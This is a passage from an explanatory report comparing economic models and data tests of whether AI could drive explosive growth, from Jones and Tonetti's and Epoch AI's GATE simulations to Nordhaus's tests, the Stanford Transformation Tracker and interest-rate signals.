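The additional years seem to come mainly from the time that ideas and machines take to accumulate. Φ measures the strength of the feedback once they have caught up with output, which they never quite do while growth is accelerating. Jones and Tonetti emphasise weak links, which take about 40 years to automate away. Weak links do slow the economy, but the 23 years already account for a low σ, which reduces Φ.

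### How the results have changed

The paper is still a draft, and the January and March versions both include a warning that the numbers may change. The table compares these versions with the May slides, which don't give σ or Φ.

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 0.3 | Not given |
| Φ if AI continues past patterns | 1.40 | 0.95 | Not given |
| Income above its old trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
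| Income above its old trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer case: growth in 2040 | No such case | 9.6% | 13% |
| Computer case: income in 2050, relative to 2% growth | No such case | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The projections that assume AI continues past patterns have hardly changed for the next few decades, even though the long-run result changed from an explosion to no explosion. The old trend was 1.4% growth in January and has been 2% since, which slightly affects the comparison. The computer case has been much less stable, with its estimate of income in 2050 roughly tripling between March and May. On such a steep path, a small change in the early growth rate makes a very large difference to income a few decades later.

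Bayesian Investor quotes a σ of 0.2 from a later version of the paper. Reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.2 should, by itself, weaken the feedback and slow growth. But growth in the computer case rose to 13%, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

### Should the past set the pace?

Jones and Tonetti accept that any simulation of the future is speculative, but argue that theirs is at least based on measurements of past automation. Earlier work had mostly shown that an explosion was possible in theory, without measuring how fast automation proceeds. They see AI as the latest stage of a process that has lasted more than a century. They regard their two calibrations as extremes and think reality is likely to be a mixture of both.

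In his February slides on *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones adds that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. In his May slides, he notes that self-driving cars, a more recent example, have already taken more than 20 years since a US government competition in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating one part can make the rest more valuable.

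Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its harms sooner, because strengthening one link does little for the chain, while breaking one can do great damage. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Critics object that a model fitted to the past assumes slow automation from the start. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls the historical part of the paper very reasonable but doubts that the forecasts will persuade anyone who expects rapid change. Almost nothing in the model is specific to AI, and a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He suggests five changes.

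One is to let researchers concentrate on bottlenecks. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion, but the tasks that hold back the economy are the most profitable to automate. That incentive should speed up the automation of the last tasks. Firms in the past had the same incentive, though, so the measured rate of 1.7% a year already includes some of its effect.

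Coey also points out that the model can't represent AI that improves itself, because it combines all ideas into a single stock, whether they are better algorithms for training AI or better ways to pack fruit. The sector model by Davidson and colleagues separates these kinds of ideas.

Another objection is that AI may change numbers the model holds fixed. It could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make ideas easier to find, or help them choose better experiments. With Φ at 0.95, even a small effect could raise it above 1. Reducing β from 3 to 2.8 would raise Φ to 1.02, and raising λ from 1 to 1.1 would raise it to 1.05.

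In January, Jones and Tonetti tested a related possibility, a one-time 25% rise in research productivity. After 20 years, output per person was 22% above its old trend, instead of 4%. They call the 25% somewhat arbitrary, but the test shows that even their slow case speeds up considerably if AI makes research more productive than past automation did.

Coey would also add digital workers, which firms could produce in any number. This would change the model less than it seems, because the model already lets machines do any task they are good enough at. A digital worker is a machine that has become good at many human tasks at once. The disagreement is about how soon such machines will exist.

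His last suggestion is to let people and machines do a task together. In the model, each task goes entirely to whichever is cheaper, so better machines never make people more productive at the tasks they keep. If AI helped an electrician find faults faster, the remaining human tasks would improve by more than 0.5% a year. The historical estimates attribute almost nothing to improvement in people's own tasks, but that finding depends on the ChatGPT measurements. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and he hasn't calculated how far his would move the dates.

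The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer among the weak links. Jones and Tonetti list examples of work likely to need people for at least several decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. The blogger expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these the economy needs to grow. On this view, robots mostly need more data and computing power, plus fairly ordinary hardware engineering, and recent research on robot dexterity suggests that software can make up for clumsy hardware.

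The logic holds for labour, because a shortage of workers no longer matters if machines do everything. But σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy or materials held back output.

The ChatGPT estimates put the share of tasks that still needed people at 19% in 2023. That share would halve in about 41 years at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, or in about 17 years at the computer industry's 4.2%. For only 1% of tasks to need people by 2030, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining human tasks every year from 2023, roughly eight times the computer industry's rate. So if Bayesian Investor is right about robots, the case that Jones and Tonetti treat as an extreme is much too slow.

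## Simulations built on computing power and automated research

Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on the past, so their model can't show what happens if AI learns new tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Other modellers start from what AI developers buy, mainly computing power and research, and work forward to the tasks that machines can do. Their models allow for a sudden acceleration, but they require an estimate of how much computing power each remaining task needs, which is a matter of judgement for work that no machine has yet done.

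### From investment to automation and back

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of the whole loop. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The loop has four steps:

- Investors pay for chips, chip factories and data centres, and for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.
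- Developers divide effective compute between training AI models and running them. More training increases the share of tasks that AI can do. More compute for running the models provides more digital workers for each of those tasks.
- People, AI and ordinary capital produce output, along with something that can't expand, such as land.
- Households consume part of this output and invest the rest, some of it in more chips and research.

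Effective compute grows about tenfold a year at the rates of progress in chips and algorithms that Davidson and colleagues cite. If that growth continued from 2026 and full automation needed ten billion times today's effective compute, full automation would arrive in 2036. If effective compute grew by only 78% a year and the requirement were the same, it would arrive in 2066.

In GATE, the growth of computing power depends on investment, which in turn depends on how profitable automation will be. An imaginary planner chooses the investment that maximises the value of everything people will ever consume. In the baseline version, the planner knows the future. If full automation will be enormously profitable, the planner has good reason to build chip factories years ahead, while real investors might wait for evidence.

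Two optional settings make the planner more realistic. One leaves the planner unsure how much computing power automation requires and updates its beliefs as results come in. The other makes the planner ignore some of the benefits research brings to the rest of society. Epoch AI expects both settings to reduce investment, which would normally delay automation.

Users can also change how easily AI substitutes for people, how much research achieves, how costly it is to expand capital quickly, how efficient hardware can become, and how much compute full automation needs. The model offers only two extremes for workers who lose their tasks, in which they either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good.

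Some of the limitations Epoch AI lists affect the date in a clear direction. The model leaves out the supply of data, so a shortage of good training data would make its dates too early. It also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which makes growth too slow at the start. Other simplifications could shift the date either way. The list of tasks never changes, although new kinds of work may appear as machines take over old ones, and the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks in estimating how hard they are to automate. If robots need a different kind of progress from chatbots, a single threshold for full automation hides the most important uncertainty.

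### When full automation is an assumption

The scenarios in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) differ mainly in how complex they assume human tasks are, and also in how quickly AI progresses. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has full automation within 20 years, and the aggressive one has it within five. Both numbers come from the range Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI.

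In both scenarios, one task is the most complex, and machines eventually become able to do it. Suppose this task needs about a million times as much computing power as machines have now, or 20 doublings. If computing power doubles every year, full automation arrives after 20 years. If it doubles every three months, full automation arrives after five.

If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, machines never automate every task. For example, each doubling of computing power might let machines take over half the tasks that people still do. After 20 doublings, only one task in a million would need a person, but some tasks always would, as in Jones and Tonetti's vanishing case. For the first several doublings, such an economy could look just like one heading for full automation.

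Growth speeds up sooner in the aggressive scenario because computing power can perfectly replace labour sooner. In the economy from the section on growth theory where machines make all the goods and do the research, growth passes 30% about 24 years after full automation, and output becomes infinite after 41 years. Applied to the aggressive scenario, with full automation in 2029, these intervals would put 30% growth in 2053 and infinite output in 2070. In the baseline, with full automation in 2044, the dates would be 2068 and 2085. The 15-year difference comes entirely from which end of Hinton's range the modeller chooses.

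### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published three scenarios for the American economy in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* is an interactive version that lets readers enter their own assumptions.

In this model, AI does only cognitive work, which accounts for 62% of employment. AI's effect depends mainly on how many tasks it can do, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it raises productivity in each one. Korinek and colleagues assume values for these three factors in 2030 and calculate the rest.

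| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| US output, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
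| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, AI does 50% × 60% = 30% of the work that people did before, up from 1.4% in mid-2026. This raises total factor productivity by about 13%. Output rises by more than twice as much because machines become more profitable and attract investment. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Unemployment cancels part of the gain in output.

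The $44.4 trillion is therefore sensitive to how quickly investors can supply more capital, which Korinek and colleagues assumed rather than measured. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 would be about $41 trillion if capital were slow to respond and $48 trillion if investors would supply any amount at today's rate of return, compared with about $33.5 trillion without AI.

Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only half the 30% that usually counts as explosive, and the model can't produce a singularity. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but don't automate anything or improve AI. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues include any self-improvement by AI in the productivity gains they assume. Growth speeds up because the assumed curves for AI's abilities and adoption rise steeply before 2030, and it must slow again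 as AI runs out of cognitive work to take over.

Their equations also show roughly where that would happen. If AI did all cognitive work, with the same gain per task as in 2030, and everyone who lost a job found another, output would be about 2.3 times as high as without AI. At 2030's growth rate, the economy could reach that level in around four years. Even if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work, output would be less than six times as high as without AI, because people would still have to do the physical work.

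The extreme scenario shows how the straight-line method of converting growth forecasts into singularity dates can mislead. Growth is 2% in 2026 and 15.4% in 2030, so the method gives a singularity before the end of 2030. But the method works only if growth causes faster growth, and in this scenario growth comes from a one-time wave of adoption.

Charles Jones is an author of both this model and the simulation based on past automation, where growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075 if AI follows the historical pattern. The two differ mainly in the assumed speed of automation. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, machines take over about 9% of the remaining human work each year, measured by wages. The historical rate was 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry, although those figures are measured by tasks instead of wages.

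The economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about which scenarios were realistic. According to Anthropic, some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some questioned whether occupations that use AI will shrink at all. The model also leaves out highly capable robots, the main reason it stops at 2030.

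Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see these numbers. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth $30 trillion* on the company's pitch to investors. That figure is nearly as large as the American economy. A scenario in which AI adds a third to output in a few years supports that kind of pitch, but the same scenario has nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed, which is bad publicity. The company has also published the equations and inputs. Critics can therefore check the arithmetic, so the assumptions about 2030 deserve more suspicion than the calculations.

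In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cites the extreme case as a reason to prepare government policy. He says growth of this size would give policymakers options that are unimaginable today, and that they "should get ready to spend". Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of output would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. That money would be available only if the growth happened, so a government that committed to the spending first would be relying on the extreme case happening.

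Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities and adoption are growing. But Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) says that other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and the scenarios diverge more sharply only towards 2030.

### An AI that takes over its own design

In Kendiukhov's model, machine intelligence becomes infinite much earlier, around 2030. The model uses estimates that a leading supercomputer in 2019 performed 10^17 operations per second and that the human brain performs 10^19. He assumes that computers keep doubling in speed every 18 months, so AI takes ten years to match its designers.

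He cites estimates of the brain's speed ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. The same calculation gives 2061 with the highest estimate. The lowest implies that computers overtook the brain around 2001 and that the singularity should have happened around 2004. The calculation would give 2066 only if the brain were a billion times as fast as the supercomputer, which is ten times the largest gap in his range.

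The date is even more sensitive to how much a cleverer engineer speeds up progress. In Kendiukhov's basic case, the exponent that plays the same part as Φ is 2. With an exponent of 1.06, AI would take 36 years instead of two to go from human level to infinity, which puts the singularity in 2065. If the growth rate rises only logarithmically, as in Ord's example, there is no singularity. Data from before AI takes over can't show which is right, because all of them fit the same exponential growth up to that point.

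Kendiukhov calls his date a lower bound. He thinks the real gap between people and machines is probably larger, and that a computer as fast as a brain wouldn't automatically be as intelligent. Chance could also delay the date. In one set of simulations without random shocks, intelligence would become infinite after 25 periods. With shocks, it took from 25 to 200 periods, and in some runs it hadn't happened when the simulation ended at 200.

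He adds that large shocks can make hyperbolic growth look exponential, but that exponential growth can't look hyperbolic. The second claim seems too strong, because over a short period, a few lucky years at the end of an exponential trend could easily look like acceleration.

His paper also describes how a singularity could happen even if AI never becomes a better engineer than people. Suppose that the economy and AI each grow at a rate proportional to the size of the other. Neither could become infinite alone, but if both start out growing at 2.5% a year, both become infinite after 40 years, which is 2066 for a start in 2026.

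### How strong the feedback is now

Kendiukhov had to assume how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure it. Its nine authors include Trammell and Halperin, whose work on research feedback is described in the section on growth theory. In an earlier note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine say they want to know whether the already rapid growth in AI's abilities will accelerate.

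They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if developers stopped adding people and computers. This self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition than a singularity. It requires that

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (improvement in AI from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research corresponds to r in the section on growth theory. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the numbers of staff and chips that produce it.

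For the other two terms, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into a single score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace of improvement from falling. A 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point on the paper's logarithmic scale.

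The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a recent Claude model makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, about three fifths of the rate needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching that rate would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

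Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4% per point. Engineering is also only part of research, which needs computing power for experiments too. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

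But the threshold is no more certain than the 9%, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for different rates of improvement, with their other numbers unchanged.

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
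|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% is already enough. The result changes at about sevenfold. The low estimates cover only the first stage of training, while the tenfold estimate covers the whole process. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on an input that varies widely between studies.

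The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the effect rose steadily from zero over that period, it would now be about 17% per point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and a model from 2026 did so 64% of the time. These numbers come from the companies themselves, and none of them measures the extra research effort per point, but they are all consistent with a rising effect.

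The speed of AI progress doesn't show whether AI self-improvement has passed the threshold at which it sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Making research more productive speeds it up without changing whether the feedback sustains itself. Feedback can also become self-sustaining before progress visibly accelerates, because at first it adds to a small base.

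The same paper finds that an industry can pass the threshold even if no company in it does. For example, each improvement worth 1 might lead to further improvements worth 0.6 at the company that made it and 0.5 at a rival that learns from it. Each company's own feedback would fade, but improvements across both companies would keep growing because the total, 1.1, is greater than 1. Calculations for one developer, such as the one for Anthropic, could therefore miss a self-sustaining acceleration across several.

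### Better algorithms without faster growth

None of this gives a date for an economic singularity, because AI could get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration, as opposed to a broad one, and consider it more likely in the near future. It would be fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Progress might stay slow in work that is harder to check, which would keep economic growth slow too.

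An acceleration might also be brief, because AI research has weak links of its own. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training, progress soon depends on the others. Some improvements have a limit, too. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the computing power available for training limits how much algorithmic improvements can help. With 10 units of computing power, AI can reach a level of at most 100, however good the algorithms get. With 20 units, the limit rises to 400. If real algorithms behave partly like this, automated researchers would soon have to wait for new chips.

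Buying more chips takes money, which creates a slower feedback loop through the economy. Better AI brings in revenue or investment, which developers spend on computers and data. A single company can grow this way long before AI visibly affects national output. But some of that growth can come from taking a larger share of the world's chips and investment, which doesn't increase the world's total.

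### How fast factories and power supplies can double

Today's equipment limits how fast the whole economy could grow. In Korinek and colleagues' calibration, machines, buildings and other capital are worth 3.5 years of output, and 5% of this capital wears out each year. If people invested all output, the capital stock would grow by 1/3.5 − 0.05, or about 24% a year. To grow by 30% a year while investing half of all output, the economy would need capital about two and a half times as productive as it is now. Chips alone would not achieve that, but robots that worked day and night and built more robots might.

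Construction time also limits growth. Data centres take a year or two to build, according to Korinek and colleagues. If power stations, mines and chip factories together needed at least two years to double their capacity, the economy could grow by at most 41% a year. If they needed five years, the limit would be 15%, and growth would never become explosive by the usual definition. On the illustrative path to 2066, growth would reach the 15% limit around 2060, when output was still less than five times today's, and then stop accelerating.

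AI computing power has been doubling every seven months, far faster than either limit, because AI chips are a small part of the economy and can draw money, electricity and skilled workers away from other uses. This pace can't last long. If spending on AI were 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed today's world output in just over four years. Cunningham and colleagues describe the risk that developers "run out of GDP" before AI makes the economy grow fast enough to pay for the next round of spending.

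Electricity is likely to run short for similar reasons. If computing power doubled every seven months and chips did 40% more computing each year for the same energy, their electricity use would still grow about 5,000-fold in ten years. If AI now used only a thousandth of the world's electricity, it would then need five times the world's current supply. Local opposition also hinders construction, and protests led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

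The planet's limits are further away. If human energy use grew by 30% a year, it would take at least 15 years to reach 1% of the energy the earth receives from sunlight, and about 32 years to reach all of it. Waste heat would become a problem long before energy use reached that higher level, and GATE includes it as a limit on computing. Using energy equal to 1% of sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, before any climate feedbacks, if the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels. Solar power would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight it used would have warmed the earth anyway.

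These limits still leave room for an economy many times larger than today's. They matter more for a finite-time singularity than for a decade or two of growth at 20% or 40% a year.

### The inputs that move each result most

| Model | Most important inputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Effective compute needed for full automation; how fast investment expands it | At recent rates, each tenfold increase in the requirement adds about a year |
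| Korinek and Suh | Complexity of the hardest task; pace of AI progress | Full automation after 5 years or 20, or never if there is no hardest task |
| Korinek and colleagues | AI's abilities and adoption by 2030 | Growth of 2.4% to 15.4% in 2030, with no singularity in any scenario |
| Kendiukhov | How strongly intelligence speeds up progress; gap between brains and computers | An exponent of 1.06 instead of 2 adds 34 years; a gap ten times as large adds five |
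| Cunningham and colleagues | Return to research; research effort gained from better AI | Decide whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration, without giving a date |

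## Tests on economic data

The simulations depend on assumptions about the future, but some of the changes they predict should appear in ordinary economic statistics before growth takes off. Nordhaus worked out what these early signs of a singularity would look like in US data and checked whether any had appeared. He hoped the results would serve as a "running scoreboard" of whether growth was speeding up, slowing down or holding steady.

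### A model in which computers replace workers

In Nordhaus's model, an economy produces goods with workers and information capital, such as computers and software. The number of workers stays the same, while technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. Whether growth explodes depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the whole economy. If σ is below 1, better computers eventually make no difference, because there are too few workers to go with them. Nordhaus gives the example of phones, which don't produce anything people can eat.

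If σ is above 1, firms keep switching from workers to capital, and the capital share rises towards 100%. With a fixed number of workers, output grows at the rate

capital share × (growth in capital's productivity + growth in the amount of capital)

A 10% improvement in capital adds 3 percentage points to growth when the capital share is 30%, and 9 points when the share is 90%. Higher output also funds more capital, which speeds up growth again. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

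Nordhaus's simulation sets σ at 1.25, and growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The table below uses the same equations with illustrative starting values: capital receives 30% of income and is worth three years of output, firms invest 20% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year.

| Year | Capital share | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 4.6% |
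| 20 | 42% | 6% |
| 30 | 49% | 8% |
| 40 | 58% | 11% |
| 50 | 67% | 15% |
| 60 | 77% | 22% |

Growth here passes 20%, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, after about 58 years. The capital share is 75% at that point, compared with about 80% in his own simulation. He uses 80% to calculate dates from real data.

In Nordhaus's simulation, workers receive a shrinking share of income, but total income grows so quickly that by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year.

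Output in this model is finite at every date, so the explosion is Type I. Kendiukhov observes that Nordhaus's tests don't distinguish a singularity at a finite date from one that growth approaches but never reaches.

Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could speed up growth by spending a growing share of their money on products that improve quickly. He looked at 89 categories of American consumer spending going back to 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which has slowed consumption growth by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if those categories had gained share, that wouldn't have pointed to a singularity, because growth could never have exceeded that of the fastest-improving product.

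### Nordhaus's six tests

The main tests concern production. The following table gives the results in the 2017 draft.

| Prediction | American data | Result | Date of 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative | None |
| The capital share rises | Up by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive | 2100, give or take 20 years |
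| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | None |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising slowly since 1960 | Positive | More than a century away |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raises productivity in other industries | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

The first test matters most in theory, because growth in the model can't explode unless σ is above 1, but the data can't show whether it is. Capital's share of income can rise either because firms substitute capital for labour easily or because new technology favours capital. Nordhaus gets a σ of 1.08 for 1948–2014 if he assumes that technology favours neither, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias. Estimates from earlier studies range from 0.7 to 1.25.

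His estimates for information capital alone are more favourable to a singularity. For information-processing equipment, σ is 1.57 from 1929 to 2015, but only 0.71 after 2000, when the equipment kept getting cheaper without taking a larger share of the capital stock.

The productivity result is clearer. Nordhaus found that productivity growth had slowed, whereas *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that acceleration is the central prediction of any theory of an approaching singularity, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's. Growth in real wages, which should also rise under the model, slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013.

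Nordhaus gets 2100 by extending a linear trend. If the capital share rises 0.47 percentage points a year from about 40% in 2015, it reaches 80% after 85 years. His summary table gives 100 years instead, or about 2117. Both dates depend on starting the trend in 2000. Since 1990, the share has risen by only about 0.2 points a year, and at that rate it would take 200 years to reach 80%.

It is also doubtful that computers caused the rise in the capital share. In the illustrative economy, the share rises by about half a percentage point a year in the first decade, much as it did in America after 2000, but growth rises with it, whereas American productivity growth was slow in that period. Nordhaus counted all income other than pay as capital income, including rent on housing and the income of the self-employed. He cites research suggesting that housing and measurement errors explain much of the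 increase.

The date for information capital is even rougher. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 4.6% of private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. If that share kept growing by 1.5% a year, it would reach 80% around 2149. But the 80% in Nordhaus's simulation is capital's share of income, and he applies it to information capital's share of the capital stock. The model doesn't show that growth would take off when this second ratio reaches 80%.

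The test of capital relative to output also has a problem, because its prediction depends on how statisticians count capital. In the illustrative economy, the value of capital falls from three years of output to ten months by year 60, because each machine becomes so productive. If statisticians instead count a machine that does twice the work as two machines, the ratio rises more than a hundredfold. Nordhaus used figures adjusted for quality, so his negative result is valid only if those adjustments are roughly right.

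### From the draft to the published paper

The conclusion has stayed the same since Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, four of the six predictions in that version had the wrong sign, and the other two implied that a singularity was at least a century away. The post adds that the best estimates put σ below 1. By 2017, Nordhaus had made σ one of the six tests and called the evidence ambiguous, which is slightly more favorable to a singularity.

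The version Nordhaus published in 2021 uses the same six tests as the 2017 draft. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls his conclusion that the singularity is not near "tentative" and claims that the tests can give early warning of one. That is a stronger claim than that the tests have shown no sign of one so far, and it depends on whether an explosion would build up as the model describes.

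### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing a similar set of tests, the Transformation Tracker (first called the Takeoff Tracker), which it updates monthly. The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share. It dropped σ and unmeasured productivity because they are hard to estimate regularly, and the ratio of capital to output because it might move in either direction. The tracker does not project a date.

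The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated its 12 indicators as follows on July 1, 2026.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of how much spending ultimately goes to capital |

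The two measures of spending show capital's share of each dollar customers spend, counted across the whole supply chain. Suppose that for every $1 a customer spends on a phone, the manufacturer pays 20 cents to its workers, keeps 30 cents for the owners of its factories, and spends 50 cents on parts. If the parts makers divide their revenue equally between workers and owners, 55 cents of the dollar goes to capital. In an industry where machines made more machines without human help, the share would reach 100%. The lab tracks the share for electronics, where it is flat or falling slightly, and for whichever industry has the highest share, where it is below its peak from earlier this century.

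The lab rates each indicator by fitting a straight-line trend to its data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and estimating how far and how long the indicator tends to stray from that trend. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019. Readings above 95% of the simulated values count as strong evidence of a transformation, those between 80% and 95% as mild evidence, and those in the lowest 20% as evidence against one.

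The simulations centre on the trend's value in 2010 instead of extending the trend, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before can count as strong evidence. For example, suppose a share has been rising by 0.3 percentage points a year and normally differs from its trend by about two points. If it kept rising at the same rate, by 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level, enough for a strong rating even if AI had made no difference.

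The lab does this deliberately, because a capital share that never stopped rising would eventually reach 100%. But this choice makes the strong ratings less impressive. The lab says both indicators are continuing their historical upward trends, and they closely match the two tests that Nordhaus found positive in 2017, before the current generation of AI.

Some indicators would also get high ratings by chance. If all 12 were only fluctuating around their 2010 levels, two or three would typically rate as mild or strong, whereas six do. The chance of that many would be only about 2% if the indicators were independent, but they overlap considerably, and software alone affects several of them. The more likely explanation is that business was already shifting towards software and other capital.

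The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in June or July. In the June version, Trammell wrote that there was still little sign of rapid automation in data on the whole economy. Only the rating for real interest rates changed between June and July, from neutral to mild.

### What interest rates should do

Most of these tests look for growth that has already happened, but real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should also respond to growth that people expect. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save today and may prefer to borrow. If enough people expect this, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. The lab credits a 2025 paper by Chow and colleagues with formalizing this argument. Highly productive machines should also raise interest rates directly, because companies would compete for money to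 buy them.

A standard rule in economics puts the real interest rate at

r = ρ + θg

Here ρ is how much people prefer to have money now rather than a year later, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With that θ, a ρ of 1% and expected growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%.

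Suppose everyone becomes certain of the illustrative path to 2066, and consumption grows as fast as output. Consumption triples by 2056, which is average growth of 3.7% a year over 30 years. The interest rate on a 30-year bond should therefore be 4.7%. The table compares this path with others that also start at 2% growth in 2026.

| What people expect | 10-year rate | 20-year rate | 30-year rate |
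|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% growth | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Singularity in 2126 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Singularity in 2066 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Singularity in 2051 | 3.6% | 5.0% | Bond outlasts the model |

The tracker follows the ten-year rate. Even in a perfectly rational bond market, that rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points if everyone expected a singularity in 2066, because a ten-year bond bought in 2026 pays out in 2036, when growth on that path is still below 3%. The 30-year rate would rise by 1.7 points.

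Uncertainty weakens the signal further. If people thought there was a 10% chance of the path to 2066 and a 90% chance of steady growth, the 30-year rate would rise by about 0.14 percentage points. This is slightly less than a tenth of the effect of certainty, because savers value extra money most in the future where they don't become rich. A higher θ would strengthen the signal. If θ were 2, certainty about 2066 would add 3.4 percentage points to the 30-year rate.

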